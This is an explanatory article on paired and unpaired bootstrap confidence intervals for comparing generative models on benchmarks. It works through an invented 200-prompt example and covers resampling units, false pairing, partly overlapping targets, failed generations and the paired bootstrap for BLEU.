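# Paired and unpaired bootstrap intervals for comparing generative models

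## What is compared, and what a bootstrap interval says

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new things of the same kind, such as text, images, computer code or molecular structures. Researchers usually compare two such models by running both on a benchmark, a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and subtracting one average score from the other. Part of any difference is due to chance, because another equally good collection of tasks, or a second run of the same models, would have given a different number. The bootstrap estimates how large the effect of chance could be by repeatedly drawing at random from the existing results and recording how much the difference in averages varies. A paired bootstrap keeps the two models' results on the same task together, while an unpaired bootstrap treats them as unrelated. The two methods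 can give intervals of quite different widths from the same data.

### The table of results

The results of most benchmarks for generative models form a table. Each row is a target, an item that a model has to generate something for. For a language model, the target is a prompt or a question. In drug design, it may be a pocket on the surface of a protein, for which the model proposes a molecule that fits, and in robotics, a starting state from which the model plans its movements. One column is for the method (the model or procedure under test) and another is for the baseline (the one it has to beat). Each cell holds at least one sample and its score. Statisticians use "sample" for a whole set of observations, but here it always means a single generated output.

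In an invented example, two language models each answer the same 200 prompts once, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Target | Method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … |
| Prompt 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all 200 | 62% | 56% |

The method answers 124 prompts correctly and the baseline answers 112. The delta, the method's score minus the baseline's on the same metric, is 6 percentage points.

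Software often stores the same table in a longer form. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library for comparing language models. Each line of its table holds an item's identifier, a model, a score and, where a model answered the same item more than once, a repeat number. The identifier is easy to throw away, but it matters because nothing else links one model's result on prompt 3 to the other's.

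Some benchmarks have no rows. For example, an image generator may be trained on photographs of faces and take no prompt, so none of its outputs has a particular real face to match. The evaluator instead compares a set of generated samples with a reference set of real data. A metric such as FID, which is common for images, gives one number for the whole set of samples. Individual faces have no scores to average, so methods built on averages need some adapting before they apply.

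### Sampling variation and the 95% interval

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52. This gap is weak evidence that the second model is better. If each question had an even chance of being one that the first model can answer, that model's number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Gaps of two questions would then be common, even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question.

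Wang uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Prediction noise comes from the model, because most generative models choose their outputs partly at random and can pass a prompt in one run and fail it in the next. When each model is sampled only once per prompt, every score contains both kinds of noise.

The standard error measures the combined effect. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would have over many repetitions of the evaluation, here with fresh targets and fresh samples each time. Nobody carries out those repetitions, but for the mean of n independent scores a formula stands in for them. In the notation of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and mean $\bar{s}$,

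$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error is very nearly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. For the method in the example, it is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it would take 800 prompts.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, so the method's interval is 55.3% to 68.7%. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which the average of many independent scores approximately follows by the central limit theorem.

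The 95% refers to coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. The true value is the mean score the method would get over every prompt of the relevant kind. It is fixed, while the interval varies between repetitions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against reading the 95% as a probability about one published interval. The range from 55.3% to 68.7% either contains the method's true mean or it doesn't. To give that range a probability, an analyst has to add an assumption about which values were plausible before the data were collected.

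If someone repeated the evaluation with 200 new prompts, the new mean would fall inside the old 95% interval only about 83% of the time, even under ideal conditions, as Greenland and colleagues calculate for two equally precise studies. The figure is below 95% because both means vary from sample to sample. The interval also doesn't account for errors that every repetition would share. If the scoring program marks a certain kind of correct answer as wrong, it will do so in every repetition, which shifts the interval away from the true value without making it wider.

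### The bootstrap for one mean

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the bootstrap as a general way to estimate how a statistic varies when only one set of data is available. For the mean score of a single model it goes like this:

1. Draw n rows at random from the n rows of the table, with replacement, so that some rows turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean score of the rows in this draw, which is called a resample.
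3. Repeat both steps B times, often 10,000, and keep all B means.
4. Sort the means and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose a model answers five prompts and a grader scores the answers 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, for a mean of 6.0. A random draw with replacement might pick rows 4, 1, 4, 2 and 1. This resample has scores of 8, 2, 8, 5 and 2, with a mean of 5.0. The next two resamples might have means of 6.8 and 5.6. With five rows, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible ordered resamples, so a computer can list them all instead of drawing at random. The middle 95% of their means runs from 3.8 to 8.0.

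Ideally, the evaluator would draw another five prompts from the population and see how the mean changes. Since that isn't possible, the bootstrap uses the five observed scores in place of the population and resamples from them. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle, which is to substitute an estimate for whatever is unknown. The resampled means cluster around the observed mean, 6.0, whatever the true mean is. The bootstrap therefore shows how much an estimate of this kind tends to vary from sample to sample, but it cannot improve the estimate itself.

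Increasing the number of repetitions B makes the endpoints of a bootstrap interval more stable, so two people with the same table get nearly the same endpoints, but only increasing the prompt count n adds data. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, a 2026 paper that gives bootstrap intervals for all its metrics, uses B = 10,000 throughout and notes that B adds no data. Its smallest test set has only 45 questions, so the intervals there are wide. Hesterberg calculates how large B must be for the share of the full bootstrap distribution beyond an endpoint, nominally 2.5%, to fall between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability. This requires 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025, which gives a B of roughly 15,000. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and considers 1,000 adequate for a rough estimate.

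Increasing B does not correct the error that comes from having few scores. The interval from 3.8 to 8.0 is too narrow, for two reasons. Five scores lie closer to their own mean than to the population's, which shrinks the bootstrap standard error by a factor of √(4/5), or 0.894. The percentile method also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five scores. The textbook t interval corrects for both and runs from 2.6 to 9.4 on the same data. For bell-shaped scores, Hesterberg's figures imply that a percentile-type interval from five observations misses the true value about 7.7% of the time on each side, instead of the intended 2.5%. With 20 observations the figure is 3.6%, and with 80 it is 2.8%. At 200 prompts the problem is nearly gone, though scores with a long tail, such as running times, can still distort the interval at much larger n.

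Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average when there are many questions, because the formula is already adequate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the formula on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, where they find its error bars are usually much too small. These positions are compatible. The formula and the bootstrap give nearly the same interval when there are many independent scores, and the percentile bootstrap does not fix the formula's problems when there are very few. The bootstrap is most useful for quantities that have no convenient formula.

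Both methods depend heavily on the assumption that the rows are independent draws from a population the evaluator cares about.

Miller imagines the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Benchmark builders rarely draw anything at random; they write, collect and filter prompts. The population is therefore, at best, the prompts that the same process might equally well have produced. Someone may also care only about these 200 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider range of similar questions. Resampling rows gives an interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is generally too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes data noise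 that a fixed set does not have.

Rows that come in groups are not independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. On real model results, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models. It compares 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups, and the pairs in each group share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals of four models by between 11% and 27% and left their ranking unchanged. An ordinary bootstrap treats every row as independent, so in both cases its interval is too narrow, and its output doesn't show the problem.

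### One list of draws or two

Comparing two models requires an interval for the delta itself, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference gives a P value below the conventional 0.05 threshold. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap although the test gives a P value of 0.03. In the running example, the method's interval (55.3% to 68.7%) also overlaps the baseline's (49.1% to 62.9%), but this does not settle whether the two models differ.

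Each bootstrap round must therefore compute a delta from a resampled mean for the method and one for the baseline. Unlike in the single-model procedure, there are now two ways to draw the prompts. The computer can draw one list of 200 prompts and look up both models' scores on it, or it can draw a separate list for each model.

Wang compares the situation to an exam. One candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second may be the better student, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, neither could have been given an easier one, so the same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second is the better student.

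The unpaired bootstrap draws a separate list of prompts for each model. In some rounds the method's list will have many more easy prompts than the baseline's, and the delta will be large for a reason unrelated to either model. The paired bootstrap uses one list for both models, so an easy draw tends to raise both means, and much of the increase cancels in the subtraction. More of it cancels when the two models tend to do badly on the same prompts. Wang plotted many models' results on two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of mathematics problems, and found that models with similar overall accuracy also tended to do similarly on individual questions.

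The single list can be built only from per-question results. Chandrahas examined which gaps between nine language models in a published table could be due to chance. The models had all taken MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions, but only their average scores were public, so the analysis had to treat their results as independent. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. With per-question results, some of those three might well have been significant.

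## Deciding what is matched and what the result should apply to

Whether to draw one list or two depends on how the results came about, so before computing anything, an evaluator needs to establish what the two methods share and what the delta should apply to. The methods may share the targets, the random seeds, the reference set or nothing, which determines whether pairing is possible. The delta may be meant to apply to these exact targets, new targets of the same kind, or newly trained models. That choice determines the resampling unit, which is whatever the bootstrap draws with replacement, such as a target, a sample or a training run.

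### What the two methods share

Evaluations usually test language models on the same targets. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, and a model succeeds if its code change passes the project's tests. The public leaderboard has one attempt per issue, so the results of any two models with complete records match issue by issue. (OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.) On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang has about 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. The results of two models then match by problem, but no answer from one model corresponds to a particular answer from the other.

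A target can also consist of several prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) measures how much a targeted change to a prompt alters a model's answers, relative to a baseline change. The resampling unit is a case, which contains the original prompt and both altered versions, so each draw includes all three. Resampling the two conditions separately would break the matching and inflate the variance of the difference.

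Models that generate without a prompt have no shared targets. For example, two face generators trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs, may have only a reference set in common. They may also start from the same random seeds, and a later section discusses whether this makes their outputs similar enough for pairing to help.

Sometimes the models did answer the same questions but the individual results no longer exist. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares two runs of an evaluation in which a language model judged the answers. Nobody kept the first run's verdicts on individual questions, so the covariance between the runs is unknown and the intervals are unpaired. The MMLU table that Chandrahas analysed is another such case. For right-or-wrong scores, the mean and the number of questions are enough to calculate a standard error, and Miller combines the two models'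 standard errors as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

If only the baseline's mean of 56% were available in the running example, its standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The delta's standard error would be √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Checking only whether the published 56% lies outside the method's own interval ignores chance variation in the baseline and uses a standard error of 3.4 points instead of the correct 4.9.

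Finally, the two models may have been tested on different populations of tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects software issues continuously and reports scores separately for issues from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. If one model has only a January score and the other only a March–April score, there are no shared issues to pair. An unpaired interval accounts for random variation in which issues each period supplied, but not for a change in the kind of issue, which would shift the delta however many issues there were.

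### Data noise and prediction noise

The right width for an interval depends on what would vary if someone repeated the evaluation. Let A be a model's score on a randomly chosen target x, and let ε stand for the random choices the model makes while generating. The law of total variance splits the variance of A into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]+\mathrm{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

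Here E_ε[A] is the model's average score on one target over infinitely many samples. The data noise is the variance of this average across targets. The remaining term, the prediction noise, is the variance between samples for the same target, averaged over all targets. Dividing their sum by the number of targets gives the variance of the mean score.

Suppose the method in the running example has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 easy prompts correctly and a 34% chance on each of the other 100. Its expected mean is 62%. Each prompt's chance of a correct answer differs from that mean by 0.28, so the data noise is 0.28² = 0.0784. The prediction noise is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.34 × 0.66, which is 0.1572. They add up to 0.2356, which equals 0.62 × 0.38, the variance used to compute the standard error of 3.4 points in the previous section. If the evaluation always used these same 200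 prompts, only the prediction noise would vary between repetitions, and the standard error would be √(0.1572 / 200), or 2.8 points.

The same law applies to a delta. When two models generate independently,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A-B]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A-B]\big]+\mathrm{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]+\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[B]\big]$$

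When results are paired by target, the data noise is the variation in the expected delta from target to target, so a prompt that is equally hard for both models does not add to it. The prediction noise from the two models still adds together, and pairing cannot remove any of it.

An unpaired bootstrap over targets includes the prediction noise of both models and the full data noise of each. A paired bootstrap over targets includes the same prediction noise, but only the data noise in the difference between the models' scores. Running both models several times on the same targets and measuring how much that difference varies between runs captures prediction noise alone.

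A bootstrap over targets includes prediction noise even though it generates no new predictions, because random variation in each recorded score adds to the spread across targets. *CodeLift* (2026), which tests a way of training models to repair software, uses eight attempts per issue, resamples only the issues, and describes its intervals as holding the sampled attempts fixed. This describes the procedure accurately, but the intervals still include prediction noise, because averaging eight attempts leaves one eighth of a single attempt's noise variance in each issue's score.

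The balance between data noise and prediction noise varies a lot. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Prediction noise made up a median of 6.4% of the variance of a model's five-run score. Wang, comparing pairs of models, found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. Differences in method help explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues measured single models, whose data noise includes the variation in problem difficulty that a paired delta cancels, and they averaged over five runs. They also used a low sampling temperature, 0.3, which makes a model's choices less random. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise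 at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### These exact targets, new targets or new models

If the result only needs to apply to these exact targets, resampling them adds irrelevant variation. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and always fails the other half, so it scores 50% every time. With 200 such problems, a bootstrap over problems would still give an interval of about 43% to 57%. That width is right for a claim about new problems from the same source, because the share of solvable problems would vary between sets of 200.

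An interval for a fixed set of targets must reflect only prediction noise, which can't be estimated from one sample per target. A single wrong answer could come from a prompt the model always fails or from one it usually passes. Distinguishing the two requires at least two samples per target. An evaluator with only one sample per target can report the interval from resampling targets, but should add that it is too wide for a claim about the fixed set.

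Treating all the samples as a single pool gives an interval of the wrong width, whether the result should apply to new problems or only to the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues did this with each model's 495 results, from five runs on each of 99 problems. The interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set.

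Researchers disagree about which scope should be the default. Ye treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as a question about those problems. Wang accepts this only where the specific questions are the goal, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Wang also criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for leaving out data noise. In most cases, the right scope depends on how the claim is worded. "The method solves more of these 500 issues" concerns a fixed set, while "the method is better at repairing software" also covers issues that nobody has collected yet. Readers generally take a benchmark result as evidence of ability, so Wang's default of including data noise seems safer. The choice can change the conclusion. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own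 questions but not across the wider range of similar ones.

Sharing targets does not commit an evaluator to the fixed-set reading. The interval from a paired bootstrap over prompts still applies to new prompts.

A claim about a training method is broader than a claim about a trained model. Training twice with the same recipe but different random seeds gives two models with somewhat different scores, and adding prompts doesn't show how much a third would differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) resamples 200 shared prompts, keeping all models' generations for each prompt together, and states that the interval does not include variation between training seeds.

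*Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the variation across tasks with the variation across training runs. It trained forecasting models on different kinds of synthetic data and tested them on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks drawn from 28 datasets. For the model Moirai-Small, a paired bootstrap over tasks put the relative difference in error between two training sets at −0.2%, with an interval of −3.7% to 3.3%, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.8%. When three new copies of the model were trained on one of those training sets, their error had a standard deviation of about 1.9% of its mean. Three copies give only a rough estimate, but an interval meant to cover new training runs would have to be wider than the one over tasks.

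### The resampling unit for each situation

The table is for cases where the delta should apply to new targets. If those targets come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, the bootstrap resamples whole groups instead of individual targets. If the claim is only about the targets tested, the bootstrap keeps every target and resamples only the samples within each one.

| Situation | Real benchmark | Resampling unit | Pairing |
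|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, one sample each | SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | Target | Paired by target |
| Same prompts, several samples each | MATH500, about 1,000 answers per problem | Target with all its samples | Paired by target, not by sample number |
| Different subsets of targets | SWE-rebench, January against March–April | Target, drawn separately for each method | Unpaired |
| Unconditional generation | Faces from models trained on FFHQ | Sample | Unpaired; any draw from the reference set is common to both |
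| Baseline known only from a published mean | MMLU score table | Target for the method; a formula for the baseline | Unpaired |
| Claim about newly trained models | GIFT-Eval, three training runs | Training run, as well as target | Paired by target; by run only if runs share a source of variation |

### False pairing

Unrelated result files of the same length can be mistaken for paired data, because a program can still subtract their scores row by row. Suppose a method and a baseline each generate 100 molecules without a target, and a checker accepts 70 of the method's and 60 of the baseline's. Sample 17 of the method and sample 17 of the baseline share only a row number, so they are not a matched pair.

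If the rows are in random order, this does little harm on average. The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

and for unrelated columns the covariance is zero apart from chance. The expected width therefore stays about the same as in the unpaired analysis, where the delta of 10 points has a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval of −3.1 to 23.1. Any particular order produces a small accidental correlation, and with 100 rows this usually changes the width by less than about 10% either way. An analyst who tried many orders and kept the narrowest interval would be reporting luck.

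Sorting both columns by score first distorts the interval much more. Rows 1 to 60 then contain two successes each, rows 61 to 70 contain a success for the method only, and rows 71 to 100 contain two failures each. The columns have a correlation of 0.80, all of it created by the sorting. The standard error drops to 3.0 points and the interval becomes 4.1 to 15.9, which excludes zero, although the molecules are the same. This can happen by accident if each model's software saves its best-scoring samples at the top of the file.

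The same caution applies when each model generates several samples per prompt. Sample 17 from one model shares the prompt with every sample from the other, not just with sample 17. As Wang points out, answers that two models generate independently have zero covariance once the prompt is fixed, so all the correlation between the models comes from their average scores on each prompt. The sample numbers therefore don't matter for pairing unless the evaluator deliberately gave equal numbers the same seed.

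The opposite mistake is losing a real match. If two files list the same 200 prompts in different orders, joining them by row number gives an interval about as wide as the unpaired one. Joining them on the target's identifier avoids this. It also guards against false pairing, because unrelated samples have no identifier in common.

### Partly overlapping targets

Benchmark results are often only partly matched. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) collected all 48 leaderboard entries for mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets different models attempt SWE-bench Verified. Only 41 recorded results for individual issues, and one of those covered 441 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Developers' own reports also cover different numbers of issues. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score used 477 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's used 489, because some issues would not run properly on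 the developers' systems.

The simplest remedy is to pair only the targets that both methods attempted and drop the rest. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, do this for models that plan how to make a molecule. Each molecule that both models attempted counts as 1 if only the first model succeeded, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise, and the bootstrap resamples these differences. An earlier retrosynthesis model was slow to run and had results for only 240 molecules from a much larger benchmark, so a paired comparison with it could use at most those 240.

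Discarding the other results can waste information. The alternative is to draw one list from all targets that either method attempted, and to let each method's mean use whichever drawn targets it has scores for. With scores on n_A and n_B targets, n_AB of them in common, the variance of the delta is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}-\frac{2\,n_{AB}\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n_A\,n_B}$$

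Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random subset of 50 of the 500 issues. Suppose the baseline has results on those 50 and the method on all 500, and their scores have equal variance σ². If the two models' scores on an issue have correlation ρ, the variance of the delta is 0.040(1 − ρ)σ² using only the 50 common issues and (0.022 − 0.004ρ)σ² using all the results. When ρ is above 0.5, the 50 matched issues give a more precise delta than the full data, because the method's other 450 results add variation in issue difficulty without matching baseline results to cancel it.

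This calculation requires the overlap to be a random selection. If it isn't, restricting the comparison changes which population the delta describes. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) compares models that write reports on medical images and need different inputs. Besides comparing the models on the reports they share, it gives results on all 1,863 test reports for the models that can handle them, so readers can see whether the restriction matters. The effect can be tiny on SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 issues and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. A reader who had only the 59.8% would know only that the score on all 500 was between 57.9% and 61.1%.

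### Failed generations

A model may return an empty answer, stop halfway or produce output the scoring program can't read. Dropping those targets is a form of partial overlap, and the missing targets are not a random sample, since models tend to fail where the task is hard.

Suppose that 20 of the baseline's 88 wrong answers in the running example are empty, and that the method answers 5 of those 20 prompts correctly. Counting the empty answers as wrong gives the original delta of 6.0 points. If the evaluator drops them from the baseline's results only, the baseline's score rises to 112 out of 180, or 62.2%, slightly above the method's 62.0%. Dropping the 20 prompts for both models keeps the pairing intact, but the delta is then 66.1% − 62.2%, or 3.9 points, and it applies only to prompts for which the baseline gave a non-empty answer. The bootstrap cannot correct for this restriction because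 it resamples only the remaining prompts.

Excluding invalid responses can shift a success rate by as much as the differences that people want to measure. The reasoning benchmark *ArgGYM* requires a marked answer region in each response. *ArgGYM* (2026) reports that counting only responses with that region raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 3.2 to 3.9 points. The benchmark uses this figure as a diagnostic and keeps the rate over all responses as the score, on the grounds that producing a valid answer is part of the task.

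Infrastructure failures are different because they may have nothing to do with the model's ability. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a test of generating graphs, planned 180,000 outputs and lost 74 to timeouts in the services that run the models. It counts these separately from 12,760 outputs that arrived but could not be parsed, which stay in the results with a validity score of zero. *SurveyLens* (2026), which tests systems that write literature surveys, traced the causes of 38 missing outputs out of 1,100. The system had written thirteen of these surveys to the wrong directory, so scoring them as failures would have penalised the model for where the files were saved.

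It makes sense to rerun outputs lost to equipment faults and to give a failing score to those the model got wrong. If the metric has no natural worst value, as with binding energy, the evaluator has to either choose the penalty before seeing the results or report the failure rate alongside a delta computed only on successful outputs.

Reruns are not always possible. Zhou and colleagues got no response from one model to five requests, all for the same hard problem, and dropped that problem for every model. This preserved the matched design and changed the pass rates by at most 0.72 points. *CodeLift* instead keeps the full set and checks the worst case. Its method was missing two attempts and a competing method was missing seven. If both of its missing attempts had failed and all seven of the competitor's had succeeded, its lead on SWE-bench Verified would have been 2.30 points.

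## Running both bootstraps on the same results

A paired interval depends on how often the two models succeed on the same prompts, so the running example needs fuller results. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 new prompts of the same kind, runs both models on them and counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method right | 90 | 30 | 120 |
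| Method wrong | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

The method scores 60% and the baseline 53%, so the difference is 7 percentage points. It was 6 points on the first 200 prompts. The models have not changed, so the extra point is due to chance.

### The two procedures

The paired bootstrap uses one list of targets for both models:

1. Match the two models' results by target identifier, which gives n rows with two scores each.
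2. Draw n row numbers at random, with replacement.
3. Compute both models' scores on those rows and subtract the baseline's from the method's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B deltas.

```
repeat B times:
    rows  = n random row numbers from 1..n, with replacement
    delta = metric(method[rows]) - metric(baseline[rows])
    save delta
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved deltas
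```

The unpaired bootstrap uses a separate list for each model, and the lists can differ in length:

1. Take the method's n_m results and the baseline's n_b results as two separate tables.
2. Draw n_m row numbers from the method's table and, independently, n_b row numbers from the baseline's, both with replacement.
3. Compute each model's score on its own list and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and take the same two percentiles.

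```
repeat B times:
    rows_m = n_m random row numbers from 1..n_m, with replacement
    rows_b = n_b random row numbers from 1..n_b, with replacement
    delta  = metric(method[rows_m]) - metric(baseline[rows_b])
    save delta
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved deltas
```

It is easy to run one procedure while intending the other, and the mistake produces no error message. If a helper function draws its own rows each time it scores a model, the bootstrap is unpaired even when the files line up. If the program resets the random number generator to the same seed before drawing rows for each model, and the tables have equal length, both models get the same row numbers and the bootstrap is paired.

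One list of draws can also work for more than two models. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) applied the same draws to every model it compared and calculated how often each came first. When it resampled whole tasks instead of questions, the model TGTree came first in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. Without the BoolQ task, the shares were 27% and 67%, so the ranking depended heavily on that task.

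When the metric is a mean, the paired procedure has a simpler form. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' scores on target i, let $d_i = a_i - b_i$, and let $i_1, \dots, i_n$ be the rows drawn in one round. The resampled delta is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{i_k}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} b_{i_k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_{i_k}$$

The right-hand side is the mean of a resample from the column of differences, so a paired bootstrap of a mean is the ordinary single-model bootstrap applied to per-target differences. The unpaired bootstrap can't be simplified this way, because the rows in one list aren't matched to rows in the other.

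### The 200 prompts worked through

In the running example, the column of differences contains 30 values of +1, 16 of −1 and 154 of 0. One paired resample might contain 95 prompts that both models got right, 27 that only the method got right, 18 that only the baseline got right and 60 that neither got right. The method then scores 61% and the baseline 56.5%, so the delta is 4.5 points, or (27 − 18)/200.

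Over many rounds, the paired deltas have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Each delta is a multiple of half a point, because one prompt is worth 0.5% of the score. The percentile interval runs from 0.5 to 13.5 points.

The normal formula gives a quick check. Miller applies the usual standard-error formula to the per-question differences. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 46 − 200 × 0.07² = 45.02, so

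$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{45.02}{200\times 199}}=0.034$$

The interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 3.36, or 0.4 to 13.6 points.

For the unpaired interval, the formula adds the two models' variances:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{200}+\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{200}}=0.049$$

| | Standard error | Percentile bootstrap | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 3.4 points | 0.5 to 13.5 | 0.4 to 13.6 |
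| Unpaired | 4.9 points | −2.5 to 16.5 | −2.7 to 16.7 |

Only the paired interval excludes zero, although both intervals come from the same 400 answers. The paired interval is the appropriate one here because both models answered the same prompts. The intervals differ in width because of the covariance between the two models' scores, which the next section covers.

The bootstrap and the formula agree to within about 0.2 points, which supports Miller's view that a plain average over many questions does not need a bootstrap. Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and estimators.

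Even the paired result is borderline. McNemar's test, a test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 46 prompts on which the models differ. It gives the probability that fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly as 30 to 16. The exact two-sided P value is 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The evalci library that Chandrahas describes uses the exact version when the models differ on fewer than 25 prompts, and otherwise an approximation with a correction for whole-number counts, which here gives 0.055. Without the correction, the approximation gives 0.039, which agrees with the paired interval. The interval's lower limit of 0.4 points is therefore weak evidence of a difference, because a reasonable change of method can move the result across the threshold.

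### Metrics that are not averages of target scores

Some metrics have a value for a whole test set but no useful value for each target. BLEU, long the most popular automatic metric for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that match the reference, pooled over all sentences. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then

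$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The factor before the dot penalises output that is shorter than the reference. A single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, which makes $p_4$ and the sentence's BLEU zero. Averaging sentence scores would therefore give a different number from the corpus BLEU that researchers report.

Pooling alone is enough to make BLEU differ from an average of sentence scores. If one sentence has 4 matches among 5 two-word sequences and another has 5 among 20, their separate rates average 52.5%, while the pooled rate is 9/25, or 36%. The column-of-differences shortcut therefore doesn't work for BLEU, and neither does the standard-error formula for a mean. The general paired procedure still works, where `metric` is the full BLEU calculation on the drawn sentences. It takes little computing time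 if the program stores each sentence's match counts and lengths, because each round then only adds up the stored numbers.

*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) described this procedure for machine translation and called it paired bootstrap resampling. A few earlier papers in the field had hinted at using the bootstrap without describing how. Koehn drew 1,000 resamples from a test set, computed two systems' BLEU scores on each, and counted how often each system scored higher. If one system scored higher in at least 95% of the resamples, Koehn concluded that it was better "with 95% statistical significance".

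Koehn's rule is less strict than requiring a 95% interval to exclude zero, because it allows up to 5% of the resampled deltas to fall on the wrong side of zero, while a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% beyond each end. It therefore corresponds to a 90% interval. In the running example, the method wins in about 97.8% of paired resamples, so it meets both criteria.

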